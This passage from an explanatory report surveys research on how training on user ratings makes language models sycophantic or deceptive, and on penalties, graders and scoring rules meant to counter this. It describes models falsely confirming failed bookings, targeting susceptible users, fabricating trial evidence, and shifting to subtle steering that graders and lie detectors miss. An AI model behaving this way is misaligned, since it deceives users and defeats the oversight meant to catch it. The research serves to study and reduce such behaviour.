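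The numbers are invented, but something similar could happen with real ratings. In Sharma and colleagues' test of misconceptions, the agreeing replies that sometimes beat a correction were also rare, top-scoring attempts. A developer could therefore miss the problem by checking only which kind of answer raters prefer on average, or by trying a new reward at low strength and extrapolating.

### Training on simulated clicks

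In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models, mostly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, simulated the users. The model in training was also Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training and already behaved well in almost all test situations.

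The method, an iterated version of Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, needs only single responses marked good or bad, the form in which companies receive clicks. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who rated its responses, and training made well-rated behaviour more likely. The team repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising. The conversations were of four kinds, with 128,000 different starting points.

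In the therapy conversations, users said that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use, and rated the model well for supporting them. The model learned to encourage violence, theft and substance abuse, sometimes with practical tips. In political conversations it came to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme. When users were undecided about a harmful step, such as trying a drug for the first time, it learned to leave out the risks. (The researchers call this last set-up unrealistic, because the simulated users enjoyed the harmful choice and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly.)

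The booking conversations are the clearest test of honesty. A user asked for a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that only the model could see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of the trip. Saying that the booking had succeeded is deception in the strict sense, because the model had seen the error. The simulated users couldn't see the failure, so their ratings didn't reflect a liking for lies. Most real users of an assistant that operates software wouldn't see such a failure either.

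These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training. But every simulated user in these first experiments rewarded the bad behaviour, which is a strong assumption for therapy, since many real people would prefer a difficult truth to encouragement in something they know is harmful. The team therefore reran the therapy conversations with only a small share of users who would reward it, identifiable from hints in their background. With as few as 2% of such users, the model learned to recognise and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The effect didn't depend on describing those users as gullible.

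Being rare does little to protect susceptible users, because the model can answer different people differently. Training maximises the average reward over all conversations, and the highest-scoring reply to a susceptible user is the same whether such users make up 2% of the population or half. A smaller share gives the model fewer examples to learn from, which may slow its learning, but also makes the harm harder to detect. If susceptible users were 2% of the population and a harmful reply raised their chance of clicking thumbs-up from 20% to 90%, the overall rate would rise by 1.4 percentage points, and an A/B test would show a small improvement.

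Paid raters are less exposed to this kind of targeting because the model normally has no information about them, whereas an assistant with memory has a good deal of information about its user. OpenAI reported that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the damage. Mixing in standard safety data did little, even when it made up 75% of the training set. They also used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. In therapy and politics, the filter caught most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about completed bookings, but it began steering users instead,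 by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. Users might never have noticed this steering, though they would eventually have discovered a missing ticket.

Standard tests often missed the change. The trained models frequently scored about the same as the original on a toxicity test and on the sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues' 2023 study. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference in scores disappeared. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not make the therapy advice much safer.

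The models' written reasoning wasn't a reliable warning either. When asked to think on a hidden scratchpad before replying, which their training had not involved, the models almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. It is unclear whether this text reflects how the models reach their answers, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion from it.

### Competing for an audience

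A sales assistant or campaign writer has a somewhat different target, because the audience chooses whom to buy from or vote for. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about eight billion parameters, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. They told the models to be truthful and required each text to stick to a real product description, candidate biography or news article. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who chose between two texts.

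One training method had the model imitate the texts that won a majority. The other also had it predict the audience's written comments on both texts. GPT-4o then checked the results for deception. Its labels matched human labels on 88 of 100 examples drawn from all the study's checks.

The table shows each gain alongside the share of deceptive texts. A gain of +5 means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the untrained one. A text counts as deceptive if it misrepresents the product, in the sales setting, or spreads disinformation, in the other two.

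| Setting | Model | Deceptive before | Gain, winners only | Deceptive after | Gain, winners and comments | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.91% | +0.08 | 1.43% | +0.52 | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 2.28% | +6.26 | 2.41% | +5.93 | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 5.70% | +2.41 | 6.97% | +3.04 | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 5.08% | +4.16 | 6.41% | +4.87 | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 1.66% | +5.44 | 3.97% | +7.51 | 4.79% |
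| Social media | Llama | 7.78% | +2.82 | 6.64% | +2.43 | 5.53% |

Deception became more common everywhere except in Llama's social media posts, where it fell. The increases were often small. One pitch for a watch case included a "soft and flexible silicone material" that wasn't in the product description. A post about a bombing raised the reported death toll from at least 78 to 80.

The paper's abstract makes the pattern look neater than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but Llama's sales gain came from imitating winners, while its rise in deception came from the other method. For elections, it pairs a gain by Llama with a rise in disinformation from Qwen. Its most striking result, however, comes from a single model and method: 188.6% more disinformation alongside 7.5% more engagement. On the 1,024 articles tested, deceptive posts rose from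 about 17 to 49.

The sales results also suggest that deception was mostly a by-product of the training and contributed little to its success. Under the second method, Llama's win rate was 5.93 percentage points above an even split, while misrepresentation rose by 0.32 points. Even if each newly deceptive pitch had turned an even contest into a certain win, that would account for only 0.16 points of the gain. The rest must have come from other changes in the writing, unless the checker missed a lot of misrepresentation. Qwen's win rate hardly rose, yet about five more of its pitches per thousand were deceptive.

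El and Zou also asked real people to compare product descriptions. The participants chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to what the simulated audience had predicted. This is good evidence that simulated shoppers can stand in for real ones in judging which pitch appeals more. It doesn't show that people reward deception, because so little of the gain came from deception.

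A second simulated audience, defined by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies, gave weaker results. The trained models still won more contests, and misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average, but social media disinformation rose by only 9.2% and election disinformation didn't change on average. Even when such training improves success with different audiences, the amount of dishonesty it produces evidently depends on which audience is judging.

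### Training a model to persuade

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect when they rewarded a model only for changing someone's mind. They used trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence, which makes fabrications easier to identify. A small model (Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-8B) played the prosecutor, and a larger one, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, played a juror and stated a probability of conviction after each of three exchanges. The reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

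With a stubborn juror who started at 10%, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the larger one. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The prosecutors also misrepresented real evidence more often and put more pressure on the juror, with phrases like "I urge you to update your belief". The models did the same outside the courtroom when they tried to persuade a buyer to view a house or gave a patient nutritional advice.

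After 100 training steps, false information appeared in 73% of trials with a neutral juror and nearly all trials with a stubborn one. Across 8,800 trials, fabrication and pressure were among the tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts, but logical argument was also associated with them. The reward did not distinguish between these tactics, so training could reinforce whichever was easiest to find.

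The models may not have recognised some of their fabrications as false. The researchers extracted fabricated claims and asked the models whether each was a true fact about the case. As training went on, the fabrications became more obvious, but the models got worse at recognising them, especially when asked in the role of prosecutor. The claims are still dishonest in the sense used here, because the models had the evidence and it didn't support them. But a remedy that relies on a model recognising its own fabrications would miss some of them.

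Wei and colleagues tested several remedies. They gave the prosecutor definitions of acceptable and unacceptable tactics, trained it beforehand on clean examples written by GPT-5.4-mini, and subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each type of unacceptable tactic it used.

| Remedy | When measured | Fewer unacceptable tactics per trial (4B / 8B) | Gain in persuasion from training (4B / 8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
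| Definitions | Before persuasion training | 6.2% / 13.8% | – |
| Definitions and clean examples | Before persuasion training | 45.1% / 16.4% | – |
| Definitions and penalty | After 200 steps | 56.7% / 55.3% | 27.3% / 26.0% |
| Definitions, clean examples and penalty | After 200 steps | 72.1% / 60.5% | 31.0% / 48.5% |

Without the penalty, definitions and examples helped less as persuasion training went on. The models sometimes correctly identified forbidden tactics in their reasoning just before using them. Another attempted remedy was to train the prosecutor to detect fabrications. It became almost perfect at this but used about as many unacceptable tactics as before. Only changing what the training rewarded had a large and lasting effect.

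But the penalty also made the gain in persuasion smaller. Training without it had raised persuasion by about 76% and 132% for the two models, though from a slightly different starting prompt. The penalty also reduced pressure more than it reduced fabrication and misrepresentation, which matter more for honesty. This may be partly because it applied only once per trial to each type of tactic, so six fabrications were penalised no more than one. The model that assigned the penalties also counted the tactics afterwards, so some of the measured improvement could come from a switch to tactics it doesn't recognise, like the gentle steering that got past the filter in the booking task.

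### Why pleasing is often cheaper than helping

In each experiment, the reward measures how someone reacts. The model can improve that reaction in at least two ways, by doing the job better or by changing the impression it gives. How much training reinforces each one depends only on how much reward it brings and how easily the model finds it.

Changing the impression an answer gives is often easier than improving the answer. In the booking task, the tool had failed and no honest answer could produce a ticket, while a false confirmation took one sentence. The prosecutor could look for a better argument in a fixed list of evidence or invent a witness. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does occasionally. Most models sometimes open with a compliment or leave out an awkward fact, so training has many such responses to reinforce. But a correct diagnosis of a difficult problem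 may never appear among the samples, in which case training can't reinforce it.

This probably also explains why training on ratings worked so well at first. GPT-3 often ignored its instructions, so the easiest way for InstructGPT to satisfy a rater was to do what the prompt asked. Once a model does most tasks competently, real improvements become harder, while flattery stays easy. The reported history of GPT-4o fits this, since heavy training on user signals made it popular without making it much better at science or reasoning. But tests of science and reasoning cover only part of what users value, so some of the popularity may have reflected real improvements in conversation.

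### Simulated users and small models

Simulated users are easier to fool than many real ones, and they don't discover a lie later, for instance by finding that they have no ticket. El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabrications. HH was public for only a few days. Real users may therefore correct much of the behavior these experiments produced, particularly when they soon discover the lie.

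Users are less likely to correct flattery about their own lives or beliefs. The result with 2% of users requires only that a few people reward harmful answers, and the thumbs-up data from Claude suggest that some do. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human raters on factual and coding questions. Those raters were judging the answers as a task, without a user's personal stake in them.

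Model size matters too, but it isn't clear whether larger models would behave better or worse. The booking and therapy results held for Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, and the other two studies relied mainly on models of four to eight billion. Today's leading assistants are far more capable. They may be better at recognising harmful requests and have more ways to earn a good rating honestly, but they may also be better at judging what a particular user wants to hear.

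These experiments probably differ most from commercial products in their reward. In all three studies, the audience's reaction was all or nearly all of the target, except where researchers added a remedy. Companies combine it with rewards for correctness, safety and much else. The experiments therefore show the direction in which a user signal pushes a model when little opposes it, but not how far a signal with a weight of 0.1 would push a large assistant whose other rewards favour honesty.

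## Penalising deception and flattery in training

The simplest way to counter a reward for pleasing people is to penalise pleasing them dishonestly. A grader scores each response for sycophancy or deception, and the developer multiplies that score by a weight and subtracts the result from the rest of the reward. In the earlier business-plan example, with a weight of 1 on thumbs-up, the flattering answer beat the honest one by 0.3 points, so any larger penalty on flattery would make the honest answer score higher. Wei and colleagues used this approach when they deducted 0.3 for each type of unacceptable tactic.

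The grader is usually another language model with written instructions, because training produces too many responses for people to score. It can also be a small classifier trained on labelled examples, or a probe, which is a simple formula applied to the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text).

### What the grader checks

A grader needs a standard, and the large developers have published theirs. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the facts in an answer should stay the same however the user phrases a factual question. A developer can easily test this by asking a question neutrally, asking it again with a mistaken opinion attached, and comparing the answers.

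Questions of taste are harder. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. The poem doesn't follow the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. The unacceptable reply praises the imagery and doesn't mention the pattern. The acceptable reply is just as warm, but points out the syllable count and suggests adding a sensory detail. The praise itself wasn't the problem, and a grader that only counted compliments would mark both replies down.

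OpenAI's rules also cover omissions and white lies. If a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them, the assistant shouldn't say she surely will. But a developer who builds a product on OpenAI's models can explicitly override the honesty rule. In one example, a company has told its chatbot to hide the fact that it runs on GPT-4, and when a user asks, the approved reply is that the chatbot isn't sure. That is deception in the sense used here, and a grader that applied OpenAI's rules strictly wouldn't penalise it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that only an explicit instruction can override truthfulness because the company doesn't want a model's factual stance to change with the mood of a conversation.

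OpenAI forbids its models to pursue revenue or sales as a goal. If a user on the free plan is short of money and has modest needs, the model should say that the free plan may be enough. The company also says it intends to optimise responses for user benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", but that wording leaves OpenAI to decide which time on the site is beneficial.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) relies more on the user's considered judgement. Claude should not flatter people or encourage heavy use that isn't in their real interest, and it should be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve should get a different kind of help. Anthropic also regards moralising and paternalism as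 disrespectful, and it doesn't treat unhelpful answers as automatically safe. A grader that applies this standard must therefore mark down lectures as well as flattery. It must also estimate what the user would endorse on reflection, which chat logs rarely show.

Deception is sometimes easier to check, because the grader can compare a reply with a record. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published with the model, defines deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's internal reasoning or the actions it took. In Williams and colleagues' booking task, a grader with access to the tool's error message would have caught every false confirmation.

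### GPT-5

After the failed GPT-4o update, OpenAI first tried to fix the problem by editing ChatGPT's system prompt. Such edits are easy to make, but OpenAI notes they change a model's output less than further training does. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the company took conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, scored the model's responses for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal.

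| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed prompts (lower is better) | Change in live use, compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | – |
| gpt-5-main, which answers most questions | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paid users |
| gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length first | 0.040 | – |

The fixed prompts could provoke a bad response, whereas the live figures came from a random sample of responses in early A/B tests. On the fixed prompts, gpt-5-main scored 64% lower than GPT-4o, close to the drop in live use, so the improvement evidently extended beyond the test prompts.

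It is less clear how much of the drop came from the new reward. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and OpenAI reports no version of GPT-5 trained without the sycophancy score. The company gives the percentage drop in live use but not the rates themselves, so readers can't tell how common sycophancy was before or after. It also doesn't say whether the grader that supplied the reward measured the result. If the same grader did both, some of the drop could reflect flattery that it doesn't recognise, a doubt that also applies to Wei and colleagues' penalty.

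OpenAI dealt with deception separately, mainly by rewarding gpt-5-thinking for admitting that it couldn't complete a task.

### Claude and relationship advice

Anthropic studied real conversations to find where its model flattered people most. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) began with a million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026, which fell to about 639,000 after researchers removed repeat users. An automatic classifier identified about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these, 76% were about health, careers, relationships or money.

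This study found the sycophancy rates quoted earlier, which were 9% overall, 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations and accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones, so Anthropic focused on them. Claude often agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, though it had only the user's account. It also helped users read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness when asked.

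Anthropic's explanation centres on pushback. Users argued with Claude in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with 15% on average in other areas. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back and 9% of those where the user didn't.

But pushback can't be the whole explanation. If pushback makes sycophancy nine percentage points more likely, six points more pushback would raise the overall rate by only about half a point. Even if Claude had given in every time a user argued about a relationship, that would account for only 21 of the 25 points. Claude must often have sided with the user from the start, perhaps because a one-sided story makes agreement look reasonable.

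The researchers listed the ways people pushed back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail. They used these patterns to build synthetic conversations about relationships. In training, Claude wrote two responses to each conversation, and a separate copy of Claude graded both on how well they followed the constitution.

Anthropic tested the result on real conversations, shared by users through the feedback button, in which earlier models had been sycophantic. It gave the new model part of each conversation as if that model had written the earlier replies. Models tend to stay consistent with what they have already written, so this test is deliberately hard. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.6. It was also sycophantic less often across personal guidance as a whole, although the new scenarios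 covered only relationships.

One user in these conversations asked whether their text messages seemed anxious and clingy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when the user objected. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. This reply drew on something the user had said earlier, instead of giving in or simply standing its ground.

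Anthropic makes no causal claim, because many things change between one model and the next and it had no version of Opus 4.7 trained without the new scenarios. The choice of test conversations may also make the newer model look better by comparison. If some of them came from Opus 4.6, they were chosen because that model had done badly in them. Sycophancy halved on this stress test, which doesn't measure how much it fell in everyday use.

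### Training on good behaviour more broadly

OpenAI researchers have run an experiment that includes the comparison both of these cases lack. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) asked whether rewarding good behaviour in one set of situations improves it in others. They defined fifteen traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model then wrote realistic conversations, each putting one trait under pressure in one of twelve fields, such as health, law or engineering. Each conversation had its own list of what a good response should do and avoid.

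In one example, a user can't find a trial of curcumin for Crohn's disease that the assistant cited earlier, and asks about it. A good response retracts the claim plainly, doesn't invent a replacement, and offers only evidence the user can check.

The team replaced 5% of a standard reinforcement learning mixture with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had the same amount of training on the standard mixture alone. A second version used only health conversations. A third kept the original conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following.

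| What replaced 5% of the training data | Evaluations | Better than baseline | Significantly better | Significantly worse | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fields, rewarded for the traits | 53 | 44 | 30 | 3 | 9.1 |
| Health only, rewarded for the traits | 19, none on health | 17 | 14 | 1 | 11.3 |
| All fields, rewarded for general helpfulness | 10 | – | 0 | 0 | – |

The evaluations came from outside the training data, and those that improved included tests of sycophancy, deception and honesty. The model rewarded for the traits also did significantly better than the third version on seven of the same ten evaluations. Since these two models trained on identical conversations, the difference must come from what the grader rewarded. Rewarding only helpfulness evidently doesn't teach honesty, even on conversations written to test it.

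The health-only result makes it more plausible that Anthropic's relationship scenarios could have reduced flattery on other subjects. Among other gains, the health-trained model was less likely to cheat on impossible coding tasks, scoring 0.40 for avoiding cheating against the baseline's 0.14.

The training raised refusals from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chat, and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment tests, where refusing is sometimes right. More refusals can make a model look honest, since a model that declines to answer can't lie. Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore looked only at cases where neither model had refused, and the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. It did no worse on tests of science, mathematics, coding and instruction-following.

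Some of the improved answers would probably get fewer thumbs-up. In one example, a user who is about to stop taking a benzodiazepine, a sedative, says they don't need a doctor and asks only for calming films. The baseline model recommends films. The trained model first warns that stopping suddenly can cause seizures and urges the user to arrange medical help, then suggests some films. The experiment didn't include a competing reward for user approval, so it doesn't show whether 5% of the data would be enough with one.

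### How large the penalty must be

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. As before, let A be 1 for a response that endorses the user's view and 0 for any other. On prompts where the user is mistaken, the developer replaces the reward r with

r(x, y) − λA(x, y),

where λ is the size of the penalty. Under Lambert's formula, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(r/β) before rescaling. Write m₁ for the average of e^(r/β) over the endorsing responses that the starting model would give, and m₀ for the average over its other responses. Without a penalty, training multiplies the odds of an endorsement by m₁/m₀. The penalty multiplies them by a further e^(−λ/β). The two effects cancel when

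λ = β ln(m₁/m₀).

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already makes endorsements rarer and the penalty is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among models that endorse mistaken views no more often than the starting model, this correction produces the one closest in KL divergence to the model that training would have produced with no penalty. The correction therefore preserves as much as possible of whatever else the model learned from the reward.

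In the invented example from the last section, a few charming endorsements outscored every honest correction, and training with β at 0.05 raised the share of endorsements from 10% to 97%. Since m₁/m₀ is about 298, the penalty needed to keep the share at 10% is 0.05 × ln 298, or about 0.285. A penalty of 0.2 would leave the share at 38%, while 0.4 would reduce it to 1%.

This precision has limits. At a penalty of 0.285, the model endorses the mistaken view 10% of the time, as it did before, but nearly all of those endorsements are now the charming kind, up from a tenth. The penalty reduces the reward for every endorsement by the same amount, so the most persuasive ones still earn the most. A developer who tracked only the rate of sycophancy would see no change, even though the flattery users heard had become much more convincing.

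The minimal penalty also does not reduce flattery present before preference training, as in the three models that Yang and colleagues examined. For such models, a developer would have to set the penalty higher than the formula requires.

The reward model needs correcting on a minority of prompts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested public reward models on factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated and scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Under best-of-N sampling, sycophancy rose on those prompts and fell on the rest.

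A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all prompts where the user is mistaken. They cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues have not tested whether their minimal penalty preserves more of a model's other abilities than a cruder one would.

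### False alarms

The formula assumes a detector that always identifies correctly whether a response endorses the user's mistake. Real graders make errors, and when sycophancy is uncommon, a large share of their flags will be false. Suppose a grader catches 90% of sycophantic conversations and wrongly flags 5% of the others. At Anthropic's overall rate of 9%, a thousand conversations would include 90 sycophantic ones, and the grader would flag 81 of them. It would also flag about 46 of the 910 honest ones, so about 36% of its flags would be false.

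| Truly sycophantic | Correct flags per 1,000 | False flags per 1,000 | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 225 | 38 | 14% |
| 9% | 81 | 46 | 36% |
| 4.5% | 41 | 48 | 54% |
| 2% | 18 | 49 | 73% |

As training makes sycophancy rarer, a growing share of the penalties falls on good answers. Progress would also look smaller than it is in the grader's results. If the true rate of sycophancy halved from 9% to 4.5%, the share of flagged conversations would fall only from 12.7% to 8.8%.

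This matters less for training than it may seem, provided the errors are random. With a penalty of 0.3 per flag, a sycophantic response would lose 0.27 points on average and an honest one 0.015. The penalty would still favour honest responses, and the false flags would mostly add noise.

Grading errors do more damage when they follow a pattern. Suppose that one honest response in ten is deserved praise, and that all the false flags fall on those responses. The grader would then flag half of them, lowering their reward by an average of 0.15 points each, and the model would learn to withhold praise from good work. A developer wouldn't see this in an overall accuracy figure and would have to test the grader specifically on good work.

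Real graders may be less reliable than this invented one. OpenAI used a language model with web access to check facts in GPT-5's answers, and this grader agreed with human reviewers on 75% of claims. When staff examined the disagreements, they found the grader tended to catch more errors than the reviewers did. So the human labels that developers use to check their graders contain mistakes too.

### Deserved agreement

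Penalising agreement also requires a way to identify when the user is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia apply their penalty only to prompts where the user is wrong, which is practical for trivia questions with an answer key. Without that restriction, a model could score well by contradicting everyone.

*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) describes a way to train a model to keep the same answer regardless of pressure but change it when the evidence changes. Each question comes with two passages of evidence that support opposite answers, and with up to three levels of pressure, in which someone asserts authority in favour of a view. The reward has separate terms for the two requirements because a model can easily meet one and fail the other. For example, a model that never changes its answer resists pressure but ignores the evidence. With this reward, a model isn't penalised for agreeing with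 a user who supplies good evidence. But the method needs questions where a developer can write convincing evidence for both answers, and it can't determine whether a poem deserves praise.

### Coldness

A model trained to disagree may become unpleasant to talk to. Anthropic describes a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy in its tests of the Claude 4.5 models. One test gave each model older conversations in which Claude might have been sycophantic, and measured how often it changed course appropriately. Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 16.5% and Opus 4.5 10%. Some of these conversations may have needed no correction, so the remaining 90% may not all be failures. Anthropic attributes Haiku's lead to training that emphasised pushback, which could feel excessive to users. Anthropic reduced that tendency in Opus 4.5 and thinks this probably explains its lower score.

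Yet Opus 4.5 did very well on a different test, in which one Claude model acted out worrying scenarios over dozens of exchanges and another graded the transcript. It and the other two 4.5 models scored 70–85% lower than the older Opus 4.1 on sycophancy and on encouraging delusions. A model that is good at avoiding flattery from the start can still be poor at dropping it once a conversation has gone wrong, so a developer who ran only one of these tests would be misled.

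The trade-off may come partly from how developers train for pushback. Cheng and colleagues found that warmth and agreement can be separated, and OpenAI's approved answer about the haiku is friendly throughout. If a grader scored tone and substance separately, a developer could penalise undeserved agreement without rewarding bluntness. People may still dislike hearing that they are wrong, even when the assistant says it gently.

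### Contested judgements

Many of the conversations in which Claude flattered people most have no reference answer to grade against. If a grader scores replies by its own view of whether a user should leave a partner, the model will learn that view and give it to every user who asks.

One response is to keep the model neutral. OpenAI's default for moral questions is to give relevant context without taking a stance, except on fundamental human rights. But neutrality doesn't necessarily prevent flattery, because participants in Cheng and colleagues' study often interpreted neutral replies as approval.

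Another approach is to grade how confident the reply is, regardless of its verdict. Anthropic objects to a model declaring that someone's partner is "definitely gaslighting" them based on one person's account. A grader can see that the account doesn't support such certainty without knowing whether the partner is manipulative. This approach fits the definition of honesty used here, but it wouldn't catch a slanted reply that hedged enough.

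*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) avoids the need for a verdict by using the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method devised for survey questions without an answer key. The model responds to the same prompt many times. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of the other responses, and an answer scores higher if it is more common than predicted. Repeating the user's view is a poor strategy, roughly because the view is in the prompt, so the model can predict that some responses will repeat it.

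The paper proves that, under its assumptions and with enough responses, answering from the model's own information earns more reward on average than echoing the user. Such a reward would have the advantage of favouring honesty directly, but it would also favour honest mistakes. If the model sincerely holds a prejudice, the method will reward it for saying so. The proof also covers only which answers earn more, not whether training would produce honesty, which the paper leaves to the optimisation method.

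### What a reply leaves out

A grader that checks claims one at a time would pass the earlier reply about the café, which didn't mention that the rent was unaffordable. OpenAI's rule against omissions would cover that reply, because it forbids deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding. To apply the rule, the grader has to read the budget, work out what matters most, and notice that the reply leaves it out.

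A grader can catch an omission when the missing fact is in the conversation. When the fact is only in the model's knowledge, the grader needs that knowledge too. A grader weaker than the model will miss such omissions most often in specialised subjects, where users are also least able to notice them. Grading with a copy of the same model, as Anthropic did for its relationship scenarios, gives the grader much the same knowledge but probably also many of the same blind spots.

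A grader's gaps matter more when it is used in training. Shapira and colleagues point out that a reply can endorse a view through selective framing, and that a detector may struggle to tell mild endorsement from neutrality. If a grader reliably catches open praise but misses a favourable choice of facts, the penalty makes choosing facts this way relatively more rewarding, and the model may learn to score well without becoming honest. Something like this happened when Williams and colleagues filtered out false booking confirmations and the model began talking users out of their trips.

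Developers can also train a model against a lie detector, such as a probe on its internal activations. Depending on the detector and the training setup, the model can become honest or just deceive in ways the detector misses.

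## Rewarding a model for admitting doubt and fault

A penalty on dishonesty works only when a grader notices the dishonesty, and a model often has better information than its grader about which facts it is unsure of and where it took shortcuts. Developers can try to draw out that information by rewarding "I don't know", an accurate statement of confidence, or a truthful report on the faults of an answer already given.

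### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Even a correct guess would have been dishonest in the sense used here, because the model didn't have enough information to state any date as fact.

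Models make up facts partly because of the first stage of training, when they learn to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't properly learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues predict that the model will make up at least 20% of the birthdays it is asked for. Later training could teach it to say it doesn't know, but the usual scoring discourages this.

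Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model that is 10% sure of an answer scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining, so guessing raises its expected score at any confidence above zero. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10. Judging by its instructions, "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with made-up content.

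Developers often use the same right-or-wrong scoring in reinforcement learning that benchmarks use, and they compare candidate models on benchmarks before release. Both training and selection can therefore favor guessing, even if no user signal is involved.

### A price on wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a rule to each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake costs t/(1 − t) points. If c is the model's chance of being right, answering earns on average

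c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t).

Multiplying by 1 − t, which is positive, leaves c − t. Answering therefore beats declining exactly when c is greater than t.

With t at 0.75, a mistake costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it does better to decline. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.)

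| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 | −7.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that some national exams already use. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state how confident a model must be before answering. Without a stated threshold, a cautious model will score best under some penalties and a bold one under others, and developers will argue about which penalty is fair. With one, a single model can score best at every threshold by adjusting how readily it answers. They also want the rule added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because a dozen tests that reward guessing easily outweigh a separate hallucination test.

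The choice of t remains somewhat arbitrary. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm a mistake does, which is far greater for a wrong drug dose than for a film's wrong release date. Kalai and colleagues consider such a penalty impractical because the harm depends on the question, the product and the user.

### Scoring stated confidence

A user is often better served by an answer with a probability attached than by a refusal. The Brier score, long used to grade weather forecasts, can reward such probabilities. If the model says it is q sure, the penalty is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. For a model whose true chance of being right is c, the average penalty is

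c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q² = (q − c)² + c(1 − c).

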